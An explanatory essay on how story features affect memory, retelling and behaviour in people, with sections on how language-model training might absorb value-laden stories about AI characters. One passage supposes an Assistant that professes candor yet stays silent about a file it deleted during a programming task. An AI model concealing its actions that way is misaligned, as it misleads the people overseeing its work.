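# Which Features of Value-Laden Stories Make Them Last and Shape Behavior, in People and in Language Models

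## The question and the background it needs

A value-laden story shows or implies that some way of acting is good or bad. Fables and saints' lives are obvious examples, but myths, urban legends and radio serials can also qualify. Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have studied why people retain some stories but not others. Separate research examines when stories change what people do. Both questions now also apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from very large collections of text that include many of the stories people have written down, some of them about artificial minds.

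A story can be famous without governing anyone's conduct. Millions of people know that Zeus throws lightning bolts, and almost none of them sacrifice to him. Gervais and Henrich (2010), in *The Zeus Problem*, point out that Zeus has every feature that one theory of religion requires of a successful god, and that whole societies once worshipped him, yet people who learn the myths today do not start to believe in him. (A few people do worship Zeus now, as Cognition and Culture's *The Zeus problem revisited* notes in reply.)

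The reverse also happens. In 1996 and 1997 All India Radio broadcast *Tinka Tinka Sukh*, a Hindi serial of 104 episodes whose subjects, according to The Communication Initiative, ranged from women's empowerment to family size and conservation. Few people outside India have heard of it. But in January 1997, 184 inhabitants of the north Indian village of Lutsaan signed a pledge not to give or accept dowry, an illegal but common practice, and mailed it to the broadcaster as a poster-sized letter. They also promised to educate their daughters and to allow no child marriages. Singhal et al. (2006) credit the serial with helping to bring about the pledge. We cannot tell from the signatures alone how many of the villagers kept it.

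### Remembering, passing on, acting

People remember a story if they can reproduce some or all of it later. They pass it on when they give it to somebody else by telling, printing or forwarding it. A story changes behavior when people who heard or read it act differently than they otherwise would have. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone may remember a crude joke for decades and never repeat it, or forward an article after reading only the headline. A listener may drop a habit because of a story and forget the plot within a year.

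The three outcomes also require different evidence. A recall test measures only memory, while counts of shares or surviving versions measure passing on. To establish a change in behavior, a researcher needs a comparison with similar people who never met the story, which is seldom available for historical cases. For example, Jack London wrote *Michael, Brother of Jerry* (1917), a novel about the cruelty behind performing-animal shows, and in the preface he urged readers to inform themselves and join animal-welfare organizations, according to CounterPunch's *Jack London Inspired Influential Animalist Group* (2014). Two humane societies founded the first Jack London Club in 1918, and about 750,000 people had joined by the 1920s, according to Be Kind Exhibit's *American Humane Education Society*. The novel may have prompted many of them to join, but its effect can't be isolated from the membership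 figure. New members received London's books free, so some may well have joined before reading any of them, and the societies had their own campaigners and magazine.

A story's influence also depends on the people who tell and accept it. A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on one kind of content more than another because of what it says. A context bias depends instead on who tells the story, how many others accept it, and what the tellers visibly do about it. Gervais and Henrich illustrate the difference with Santa Claus. Belief in Santa fades in late childhood, when the description of him is the same but the people around the child stop leaving out cookies and milk. They conclude that content may explain why an idea becomes widespread, but that context is needed to explain why people commit to it. This may not hold for every kind of story, but it is a reason not to assume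 that a memorable story is also influential.

### Three phases of human transmission

Content can gain an advantage at more than one point as it passes from one person to the next. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, organizes the research by three phases that the psychologists Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas proposed in 2014. They were criticizing their field's reliance on the transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant retells what the previous one produced, as in the telephone game. Participants don't choose what they read or what they pass on, so the method mostly tests memory.

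The old Halloween legend of a stranger who hides a razor blade in a child's apple can illustrate all three phases.

- Choose-to-receive is the phase in which a person attends to some material and selects it. A parent scrolling through a neighborhood page passes over a notice about parking and opens the post about the apple.
- Encode-and-retrieve is the storing of the material in memory and its later recall. A week on, the parent still has the apple and the blade but has lost the name of the town.
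- Choose-to-transmit is the selection of material to give to others. The parent tells an old friend, and says nothing to a new colleague for fear of seeming morbid.

The same content can do well in one phase and badly in another. A revolting detail may hold a person's attention and stay in memory but make the story awkward to tell. How much memory matters depends on the medium. A tale that spreads only by word of mouth has to be remembered at every step, whereas people can forward a message without remembering it. The phases also affect one another. Stubbersfield notes that recall is partly reconstruction, and that telling a slanted version can alter the teller's own memory of the original.

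This scheme leaves out action. The parent may throw out the apples whether or not anyone else ever hears the story. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017), in *Cognitive Evolution and the Transmission of Popular Narratives*, mention this legend as one that has influenced parents, but they mainly argue that urban legends spread because they exploit content biases, not because they carry useful information. If they are right, wide circulation is poor evidence that a story is true or that acting on it would be wise.

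### How developers make a language model

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed. This growth happens in stages, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text. For each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p* and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a token given a probability of one in a hundred. The program repeats this trillions of times. To continue a story in which David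 wants the same promotion as Linda, who has asked him for a reference, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows as well as the grammar of the sentences. Developers call the result of pretraining a base model, and it can continue an evil character's speech as readily as a good character's.

Midtraining is a shorter training stage on selected or specially written documents. The model usually still learns to predict the next token. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They define it as an intermediate phase that uses more specialized data than pretraining but keeps some general text in the mixture.

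Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers do this partly by training the model to imitate examples and partly by using reward. With reward, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

The amount of text in each training stage matters for any story included in it. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and midtraining about 1.9 trillion. Post-training included reward-based training in five areas, such as web search and scientific reasoning, followed by training on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. A 100,000-word novel is well under a millionth of even that last stage. Much of the text is also synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote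 it. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining.

### The Assistant and its identity

Researchers call the character that a chat model presents to its users the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. The comparison has a literal basis, because even a base model will serve as a crude chatbot if its input looks like the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. The likeliest continuation is then a helpful reply. Post-training refines the Assistant character without necessarily removing the model's ability to write others. A user who asks for a villain's monologue, for example, will usually get one.

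Model identity means three things: what a model says it is, the values it states, and the conduct it shows consistently across situations. A model may deny having human consciousness when asked directly, then describe a human being's day when asked to write its own diary. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines this kind of inconsistency, which makes any single answer weak evidence of an identity. Post-training can also teach a model to describe itself as careful without making it careful, so researchers collect questionnaire answers and samples of behavior separately. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares personality inventories with behavioral tasks, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-reports with human ratings of what the same models wrote.

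### Five points at which a story's features could matter

Suppose somebody writes a story about a ship's computer that reports its own navigation error to the captain, even though it knows the crew will replace it. For this story to make an Assistant more honest about its mistakes, several steps have to succeed, and a feature of the story might help or hinder each one.

1. Copies in the training text. If people loved the story, the collection will hold the original along with reviews, summaries, parodies and imitations. If they forgot it, there may be one page or none.
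2. Learning per copy. Some texts change a model's predictions more than others. A passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly carries a small penalty and leaves little to learn.
3. Application to itself. A model can learn that this ship's computer is honest in the way it learns that Iago is treacherous, as a fact about a character. The lesson reaches the Assistant only if training also connects the two. Marks and colleagues expect such a connection, on the hypothesis that the Assistant draws on the AI characters in its training text.
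4. Survival through later training. A lesson from pretraining or midtraining has to outlast everything that comes after it. Post-training may reinforce it, leave it alone or wear it away.
5. Conduct. An Assistant might praise the ship's computer, state that it values candor, and still keep quiet about a file it has deleted in the middle of a long programming job.

Only the number of copies directly resembles human retelling, because human retelling produced the copies. People chose what to read, remembered some of it and passed some of that on, and what they wrote down became training text. Findings from experiments on human memory and sharing should therefore apply here, though developers also change the number of copies. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, removed duplicates from its whole pool of candidate midtraining text, leaving 2.86 trillion tokens,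 and then drew a schedule of about 600 billion tokens from that pool. A filter that looks for matching passages catches exact copies of a web page more easily than retellings in new words, so a story that people like to vary may keep more of its copies than one they quote exactly.

At the other four points the likeness is weak at best. Developers choose what a model receives, and the model processes every token of it, dull or thrilling. Learning per copy somewhat resembles human encoding, but the penalty −log *p* contains no term for disgust or amusement, so if emotional stories do affect a model more, the cause must lie in the words and their predictability. A person who hears a fable already has a character and a history to apply it to, whereas a base model sees thousands of characters in pretraining before post-training selects the one it will speak as. People forget and change their minds,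 but they are not trained on billions of words of corrective examples between hearing a story and acting on it, as models can be. Conduct looks the most familiar of the four, since people also profess values they do not act on, but the gap in people is no guide to its size or causes in a model.

In language models, the closest equivalent to retelling is the synthetic document, a text that one model writes to train another. People usually choose the subject and decide what to keep, so they still make most of the choices that matter when stories pass from person to person.

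A feature can therefore help a story at one point and do nothing, or do harm, at another. People have written a great deal about HAL 9000 and the Terminator, perhaps because frightening machines make good stories, and Marks and colleagues count both among the bad role models that an Assistant might draw on. The story of the honest ship's computer may never find a human audience, but developers who want a model to learn from it can generate thousands of versions and add them directly to the midtraining data. Its appeal to human readers then doesn't affect how many copies the model is trained on.

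## What people remember of a story

A person who retells a story from memory can use only the parts they remember. Psychologists measure what people remember by giving them a text, waiting minutes or days, and asking them what it contained.

### Stories against essays and statistics

Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, pooled experiments from 37 articles that compared narratives with expository texts, such as essays and textbook passages. They reported each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The average across 150 comparisons was 0.55 in favor of narratives, and for memory alone it was 0.72. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.72 means the average story reader scored higher on memory than about 76% of essay readers.

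These averages look firmer than they are. The total sample was 33,078 people, but about three quarters of them came from one study of a reading-comprehension test, which did not measure memory. Among the memory studies, the less precise ones tended to report larger advantages for stories, which is what we would expect if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. (Mar and colleagues warn that large differences between studies can produce the same pattern.)

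A story about a lost dog and an essay on soil chemistry differ in content as well as form, but only eight studies tried to match the content of the two texts. Their average *g* was 0.57, about the same as the rest, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, which is consistent with stories having no advantage. One direct comparison found very little advantage for the narrative. Wolfe and Mienko, in *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, taught 90 undergraduates the same facts about the circulatory system through either a narrative or an expository text. According to the scores that Mar and colleagues list, readers of the narrative recalled about 34% of the material and readers of the exposition 30 or 31%.

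Readers generally remember stories better than essays, probably in part because they already know a lot about people. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting her, readers infer that she is hurt without being told. They can make fewer such inferences from an essay on an unfamiliar subject. If so, some of the advantage comes from familiar content, and putting facts about the circulatory system into a plot shouldn't help much.

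Only four of the studies tested people after a delay. In one of them, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told 985 people about three imaginary products and asked them to guess how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. With no further information, the sensible guess was 50%. For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review with a story of six or seven sentences. In one such story, Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant and vowed never to return. For the third, they saw nothing more. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later, and accurate guesses raised their chance of winning $30.

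The statistics moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points at first and by only 5.6 points a day later. The stories moved them by 18.3 points and then 12.3. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports a loss of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. The difference can't simply mean that stories are more persuasive, because the study compared each person's second guess with their first, and the statistics had slightly more effect on the first day. In a direct test of memory, 61% of participants correctly recalled what kind of information they had seen and whether it was favorable when it was a story, against 27% when it was a statistic.

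Graeber and colleagues attribute most of the gap between stories and statistics to interference, in which similar memories get confused with one another. Review counts for different products look much alike, while a detail such as stale fish is tied to one restaurant. Several further experiments support this explanation. The gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and stories had less lasting effect when they resembled one another. Asking people to imagine a typical review behind a statistic made the statistic's effect last longer, although it didn't change their immediate guess. Emotional tone mattered less, and 49% of readers recalled the information correctly even when the story's details were neutral.

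If interference is the main cause, a story's advantage depends on what else its audience has heard. A fable about a greedy fox should be much easier to confuse with others if the audience has already heard nine like it. The advantage also doesn't show that a story is accurate, since people remembered Justin's one bad meal better than a summary of 13 reviews.

### How a story's events connect

People also remember some events of a story and forget others. One explanation is based on cause and effect, and researchers test it by drawing the story as a network of events. *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts* (Fletcher and Bloom, 1988) links event A to event B if, in the circumstances of the story, B would not have happened without A. This rule covers motives and enabling conditions as well as physical causes. The following network shows the links in a short story about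 a ferryman.

| Event | Direct causes | Direct consequences | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A merchant drops a purse on a ferry. | none | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 2. The ferryman finds the purse. | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3. The ferryman eats his lunch. | none | none | 0 |
| 4. The merchant comes back to search the boat. | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5. The ferryman hands over the purse. | 2, 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6. The merchant tells the whole town that the ferryman is honest. | 5 | none | 1 |

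The count includes only direct links. Event 5 also could not have happened without event 1, but event 1 leads to it through events 2 and 4. Every event except the lunch lies on a causal chain from the opening to the outcome.

The psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek reported in 1985 that people recall an event better if it has more causal connections and if it lies on the story's causal chain. Fletcher and Bloom found the same with 48 undergraduates and eight ten-sentence stories. In one story, a farmer drops a stone on his cat's tail so that the angry cat will scratch the dog, whose barking will frighten a stubborn donkey into the barn. Fletcher and Bloom divided each story into small statements and measured how often students recalled each one. They tested three predictors separately. Whether a statement's event lay on the causal chain explained 24% of the variation in recall,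 its number of causal connections explained 22%, and the number of other statements that mentioned the same person or thing explained 2%. All three together explained only 27%, because the first two overlap heavily.

Fletcher and Bloom trace the effect to the limits of short-term memory. A reader can keep only a few statements in mind while taking in the next sentence. They propose that readers keep the latest event that has a cause in the story but no consequence yet. In the ferry story, the found purse would stay in mind through the ferryman's lunch, because nothing has come of it. Each sentence the reader holds the event in mind gives another chance to store it. If a reader who holds a statement in mind for one sentence later recalls it with probability *p*, a reader who holds it for *k* sentences recalls it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.2, the probability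 rises to 49% after three sentences. A model that combined how long readers hold each statement with the links they can notice in that time explained 31% of the variation in recall. An older model, in which readers hold on to statements according to topic and recency, explained 21%. Fletcher and Bloom were surprised that the predictions got worse when they assumed readers also keep the character's current goal in mind.

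Causes in stories are often several scenes away from their effects. Lorch's *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* used speeded recognition tests to find out whether readers store only the links between neighboring events or also those between distant ones. The results suggested that readers store both.

*Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* (Lee and Chen, 2022) used films instead of ten-sentence texts. Fifteen people watched ten short movies in a brain scanner and then described the plots aloud from memory. Independent coders marked the pairs of events they considered causally related, and the strength of each link was the share of coders who marked that pair. An event's causal centrality is the sum of the strengths of its links, adjusted for the movie it comes from. If every coder linked the event where the ferryman hands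 over the purse to events 2 and 4, but only half linked it to event 6, its sum would be 2.5. Lee and Chen built a second network based on how similar the events were in content, using software that turned written descriptions of them into lists of numbers. Two quarrels in the same kitchen might have a strong link in this network even if neither caused the other.

An event's causal connections and its similarity in content to other events each predicted recall, even after Lee and Chen controlled for the other. Viewers recalled the most causally central 40% of events in each movie more often than the least central 40%, by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points. When events were ranked by similarity in content, the difference was 6 to 12 points. A preregistered online experiment with 393 people and ten other movies showed the same pattern. People did not remember the first and last events especially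 well, though they usually do remember the first and last items in a random list better.

The effect is smaller in films than in the short texts. In films, causal centrality had a correlation of 0.29 with recall, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall between events. Neither Fletcher and Bloom nor Lee and Chen changed an event's causal connections while keeping the event itself the same. A climax usually has many causes and is also exciting, so people may remember it because of the excitement rather than the connections.

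The theory also implies that readers should be more likely to forget a stated moral than one the plot depends on, though these experiments did not test this. The ferryman's honest act has more connections than anything else in the story, so people should remember it well. A last line declaring that honesty is the best policy would neither cause nor result from anything in the plot.

### Counterintuitive content

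Counterintuitive content, such as a tree that listens, breaks an ordinary expectation about a kind of thing. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed in the 1990s that people sort the world into a few basic categories, such as person, animal and object, and assume certain things about every member of each. A cat that remembers tomorrow breaks one of these assumptions, while a man with forty cats is bizarre but breaks none. Counterintuitive content doesn't have to be surprising. Stubbersfield notes that a ghost that passes through a wall counts as counterintuitive even for people who know ghost stories well and expect ghosts to do that.

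Boyer predicted that people would best remember ideas that violate only one or a few expectations. A listening tree attracts more attention than an ordinary one, and people can still fill in its roots and leaves from what they know about trees. When an idea violates too many expectations, people can no longer fill in the rest this way. Teaching slides from the Cultural Evolution Society give the example of an invisible, weightless ladder that talks, reads minds and is in two places at once.

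The first experiments supported Boyer. Barrett and Nyhof (2001), in *Spreading non-natural concepts*, gave 48 American college students folk stories from an unfamiliar culture, and the students recalled items that violated expectations better than mundane ones. In later experiments in the series, which also involved retelling, the advantage was still present after three months. Boyer and Charles Ramble found a similar advantage in France, Gabon and Nepal, according to Stubbersfield's review. In 2006, Ara Norenzayan and colleagues varied the proportion of counterintuitive ideas in lists. People recalled lists best when such ideas were a minority, and worse when they made up most or all of the list.

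That last result concerns the number of strange ideas in a list, not the number of violations in a single idea. It suggests that strange things stand out against an ordinary background. People often take it as support for the claim about a few violations, but it does not show that a tree with one violation is more memorable than a tree with three. Estimates of the best number also differ. The Cultural Evolution Society's slides cite one study for one or two counterintuitive elements and another for two or three.

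One difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to count how many expectations an idea violates. A ghost might violate one, because it is a person without a body, or several, because it is invisible, walks through walls and exists after death. A researcher who already knows that ghosts are popular may be tempted to count only one. It is also unclear whether violations of basic categories need their own theory. Stubbersfield cites a 2014 study by Porubanova and colleagues in which people remembered violations of cultural expectations better than violations of basic categories. If violations of learned customs are remembered as well or better, ordinary surprise may explain much of what Boyer attributed to a special class of ideas.

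According to *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales*, the earliest experiments found the predicted advantage, but more recent ones gave mixed results. *Refining and Testing “Counterintuitiveness” in Virtual Reality* (2012) reports an experiment in the online world Second Life that found only partial support across cultures. Context may be one reason for the inconsistency. Stubbersfield describes work by Afzal Upal and colleagues in which the advantage depended on the surrounding text, and a later study by Upal in which it appeared only when the strange idea helped make the text coherent.

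The causal network matters to this dispute because strange items differ in how connected they are to the rest of the story. A listening tree that overhears a murder and names the killer has several connections, whereas one that the hero walks past on the way to market has none. In real folk stories like those in Barrett and Nyhof's first experiment, the plot may often depend on the strange items, so some of their advantage could come from their connections. There is reasonably good evidence that one strange element can help people remember an otherwise ordinary story, at least when the plot uses it. The evidence for any exact number of violations is much weaker.

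### Recall, sharing and belief

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes or days, so they are weak evidence about stories that last for generations. People may also remember a story without wanting to pass it on. Stubbersfield cites a 2020 study by Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in which positive wording made people more willing to share arguments about vaccines but did not make the arguments more memorable. In another study he cites, European Americans and East Asian Americans did not differ in what they could recall, but European Americans reported more positive memories because they considered them more relevant to report.

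People can also remember a correction without fully adjusting their beliefs. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, sometimes with a matching story. They then told participants that some of the verdicts were about a different company and so were irrelevant to their guess. People who had seen only the verdict moved almost all the way back to their starting point, keeping about 1 percentage point of the verdict's effect. People who had also seen a story kept about 4.2 points. Forgetting can't explain this, because the researchers made the correction prominently and in the same session.

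The effects on belief and memory also depended on different features. The extra effect on belief disappeared with neutral stories, but neutral stories in the experiment by Graeber and colleagues kept most of their advantage in memory. Making a story memorable may therefore require different features from making it persuasive.

These experiments are even weaker evidence about values, because they asked people to recall texts, answer questions and make guesses. None of them tested whether readers of a story like the ferryman's would keep money that wasn't theirs.

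## Retelling experiments: what survives from person to person

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the transmission chain, the experimental version of the telephone game, in *Remembering* (1932). His participants wrote each version down from memory. The best-known story he used is "The War of the Ghosts," a Native American tale about a young man who joins a war party and learns that his companions are ghosts. Bartlett's English retellers replaced the canoes with boats and often left out the ghosts. According to *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018), Bartlett found that retellers rationalize, inventing causes for parts of a story that make no sense to them.

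Researchers still run transmission chains in much the same way, but they now count what survives. They divide the original text into propositions, which are small units of meaning such as "Nigel returned to his bike" or "the bike had a flat tire." Coders then look for each proposition in each retelling and accept any wording that keeps the meaning. If the original has eight propositions and the fourth retelling contains five of them, its transmission fidelity is 62.5%. Adding new material doesn't lower this score, so some researchers count additions separately.

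### How small advantages compound

Suppose people keep one kind of detail with probability 0.9 each time they retell a story, and another kind with probability 0.8. A small memory experiment could easily miss that difference. But a detail that people keep with probability *p* survives *n* retellings with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so after four retellings 66% of the first kind are left and 41% of the second. After ten, the figures are 35% and 11%.

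This formula assumes that a detail is equally likely to be lost at every retelling, but in real chains it isn't. He, Breithaupt and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings*, analyzed 25,728 retellings from chains of three people. The original stories averaged 183 words, and the three successive retellings averaged 87, 66 and 50. The first retellers cut more than half of the text, while the second and third each cut about a quarter of what they received. A likely reason is that the first reteller drops the details hardest to remember, which leaves easier ones for everybody else. In the extreme case, everyone would remember the same half of a story and nobody the rest. All the loss would then come in the first retelling, and no advantage would compound. The formula therefore probably overstates how fast a small advantage grows.

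### Drift toward what people expect

Retellers also change details. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such changes lead to under certain assumptions. They studied language, which each generation learns from people who learned it the same way, but a simple story can illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose people retell a story about a thief, and the only detail they can get wrong is whether the thief was punished. Before hearing the story, every listener expects punishment with probability 0.8, because most such stories end that way. Tellers are careless and misstate the ending one time in ten. If a listener hears that the thief went free, the probability that the teller meant punishment is, by Bayes' rule, (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The listener then picks an ending at random with these probabilities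 and tells it to the next person.

| Position in the chain | Chance of believing in punishment if the original thief went free | Chance if the original thief was punished |
|---|---|---|
| 1st listener | 37% | 91% |
| 2nd listener | 57% | 86% |
| 4th listener | 74% | 82% |
| 10th listener | 80% | 80% |

By the tenth listener, the original ending makes practically no difference. The chain has arrived at the 80% that everyone assumed before hearing anything.

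In the general proof, *P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability that learners give to a hypothesis *h* before hearing a telling, and *P*(*d*|*h*) is the probability that someone who believes *h* produces the telling *d*. If people at one position in the chain hold hypotheses in proportion to the prior, the next listener hears *d* with probability *P*(*d*) and adopts *h* with probability Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*h*|*d*)*P*(*d*), which equals *P*(*h*). That listener's hypotheses therefore also follow the prior, and a chain will approach the prior from any starting point as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. Griffiths and Kalish had already shown in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* that the amount of information in each telling affects only how fast this happens.

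The assumptions are strong. All learners must share one prior, know how often tellings go wrong, hear a single teller and have no other way to check the facts. They must also choose an ending at random, in proportion to how probable they think each one is. If the listeners in the example always chose the more probable ending, they would believe whatever they heard, and the chain would settle at 50% regardless of the prior. If tellers got the ending wrong a quarter of the time, these listeners would always choose punishment, whatever they heard.

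People who retell stories surely break several of these assumptions, so we can't use the proof to predict what will happen to a particular story. But it is a reason to expect chains to favor what their members already believe. Those beliefs need not be universal, because priors can be innate or come from the surrounding culture, as the tutorial *Model 16* points out. A story about a disobedient daughter might therefore change differently in two neighboring towns.

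*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which people retold a story along a chain. Some of its details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first two people in the chains passed on the contradictory details, but toward the end the stereotypical ones survived better. One listener can therefore pass on unexpected details that are lost over a whole chain, so memory experiments on strange content call for caution. In Barrett and Nyhof's retelling experiments, merely bizarre details often disappeared, although counterintuitive ones lasted better.

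*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* separates information that is easy to store from information that people guess when their memory fails. An expected detail in a story, such as a thief's punishment, might still be in the tenth retelling because everyone remembered it, or because the sixth person forgot the ending and guessed it. Coders who count surviving propositions would score both cases the same.

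### Other people, bad news and strange animals

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), used ten chains of four people to test whether people pass on social information better than other information. In the first experiment, retellers kept more gossip (information about intense relationships between other people) than information about one individual's behavior or the physical environment, and they reproduced it more accurately. The second experiment controlled for the texts' narrative coherence. Gossip kept its advantage, but ordinary social interactions did just as well, so apparently a text survived better if it described people interacting, whether or not it involved scandal. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* suggests that the data might instead reflect a preference for narratives over factual information, although the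 second experiment's control for coherence partly answers this.

Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found in *The sky is falling* that negative events survived retelling better than positive ones. They passed a story containing clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. Retellers increasingly gave the ambiguous events a negative meaning, and did so more in chains where the negative events had survived well. Making participants anxious beforehand had no effect.

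In an online discussion of the experiment, Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), Thomas Müller pointed out that the story had no neutral events for comparison, so positive events might also have an advantage over neutral ones, though a smaller one than negative events have. Piers Kelly wondered whether people would have done the same with a story they thought was true. Fiction needs problems, so people who want to tell a good story have a reason to keep them in.

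Kelly's explanation is incomplete, because chains also make factual messages more negative. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a 2015 experiment by Moussaïd et al. in which messages about a controversial topic shifted toward negative statements. In Jagiello and Hills' own chains, later participants tended to disregard the positive side of balanced information, according to Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads*. *Negatively biased credulity and the cultural evolution of beliefs* proposes an evolutionary reason. Someone who ignores a true warning about a snake may die, while someone who believes a false one only takes a longer path. If this is right, people should favor news of hazards over other unpleasant news.

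Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), compared several kinds of content within the same stories. A professional author wrote two creation stories of about 850 words each, with a mix of content similar to that of five real creation stories, including Genesis. The 163 participants, from Britain and the United States, heard one story in a prestigious accent and the other in a less prestigious one. After each story, they played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold the story aloud. They did not retell it to other participants who then passed it on, so the experiment covers only the first step of transmission.

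Participants recalled 14.3% of the propositions. Berl and colleagues report the effect of each feature as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of recall. The ratio was 1.16 for the prestigious accent, 1.86 for information relevant to survival and 7.56 for biologically counterintuitive content, such as an animal that turns into another species. A proposition with a 10% chance of recall would rise to about 11% with the prestigious accent, 17% with survival content and 46% with counterintuitive biology. The ratios for social content and negative emotional content fell between those for survival and counterintuitive biology. Positive emotion, cause-and-effect statements and violations of physical or psychological expectations had no clear effect.

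The largest effect is one of the hardest to interpret, partly because in one story spiders turn into other animals four times in a row, and this repetition may have helped people remember it. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 3.9 to 14.6. The measured features, including facts about the participants, explained only about 11% of the variation in recall, so knowing a sentence's type of content helps only a little in predicting whether a given person will repeat it. Adding the remaining differences between individual people and between individual propositions raised the share explained to 52%.

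The accent mattered most for propositions without the special kinds of content, which suggests that people rely more on the narrator when the material itself offers little. But a posh accent on a recording is a poor test of how much a teller such as a priest or a grandmother matters. The small effect is also weak evidence about Gervais and Henrich's argument, because they held that the teller matters for commitment to an idea, and Berl and colleagues measured recall.

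### Good and bad conduct

Participants in this experiment recalled 6.6% of the moral content, the lowest share for any type of content, but moral content had no clear effect on recall once the analysis accounted for other features. Berl and colleagues contrast this result with Stubbersfield et al. (2019), who designed two transmission chain experiments specifically to test moral content.

Stubbersfield's team wrote pairs of vignettes, each 19 to 62 words long. Both versions in a pair had the same outcome, but in one of them somebody caused it on purpose. In one pair, Nigel finds his bike has a flat tire and has to walk two miles home in pouring rain. In the neutral version a thorn punctured the tire, and in the moral version somebody slashed it. Other vignettes described deliberate good deeds. A separate group of 133 people rated how morally good or bad each vignette was, along with its social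 and survival content. Then 40 people in ten chains of four retold ten vignettes, knowing that the next person would read what they wrote.

Retellers kept the moral versions no better than the neutral ones. The moral detail, such as the slashing, reached the end of 60% of the chains that started with it, about what we would expect if each reteller had an 88% chance of keeping it. But each additional point in the rating for moral goodness multiplied the odds that a proposition survived by about 2.2. The rating for moral badness made no reliable difference.

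The second experiment used new vignettes and 36 new people in twelve chains of three. Moral goodness again helped vignettes survive, though the effect was smaller, a factor of about 1.5 per point. This time, electrodes on participants' palms measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal. Retellers preserved the more arousing vignettes slightly less well, although many psychologists had assumed that emotional stories spread because they are arousing. The estimate was −0.70 with a standard error of 0.66, so the data are also compatible with no effect of arousal, or a small positive one.

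Some vignettes in the second experiment also ended with a reward or punishment. In one, Jackie's partner secretly adds urine to the children's breakfast smoothies for its supposed health benefits, and in the longer version the couple then have a big fight about it. These consequences did not help a vignette survive, although people often suppose that fables last because they reward virtue and punish vice. When the original act was accidental, the consequences seemed to make the vignette survive less well, perhaps because punishing an accident makes little sense. However, a vignette of a few dozen words is very different from a fable and gives the reader little time to want justice.

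The findings that good conduct and bad news each have an advantage in retelling may not conflict, because Bebbington and colleagues classified events and Stubbersfield's team rated conduct. A hurricane is a negative event that involves no wrongdoing. If a woman shelters forty neighbors from it, the story contains both a disaster and a good deed, and both might help it survive retelling. Neither team tested such combinations, but the idea fits many stories of rescue and martyrdom.

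Stubbersfield's team favor an explanation based on reputation. The retellers were writing for a stranger, and a person who passes on tales of kindness makes a better impression than one who dwells on cruelty. In support, the team report that an ordinary memory test with the same vignettes showed no advantage for good conduct. They also cite van Leeuwen et al. (2018), who found that people preferred to pass on positive, calm vignettes to strangers rather than negative, arousing ones. Stubbersfield later argued in his review that some content biases work mainly through memory and others mainly through the decision to share. The advantage of good conduct would then come mainly from the decision to share.

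This explanation is plausible, but the instructions asked people to reproduce each vignette as accurately as they could, which left them little room to manage their image except by making less effort with the nasty ones. It also fits poorly with the results from Bebbington's chains. If those participants expected a stranger to read their versions, the same motive should have led them to tone down the bad news, but they made it worse. Perhaps reporting a misfortune doesn't reflect on the teller the way reporting a cruelty does.

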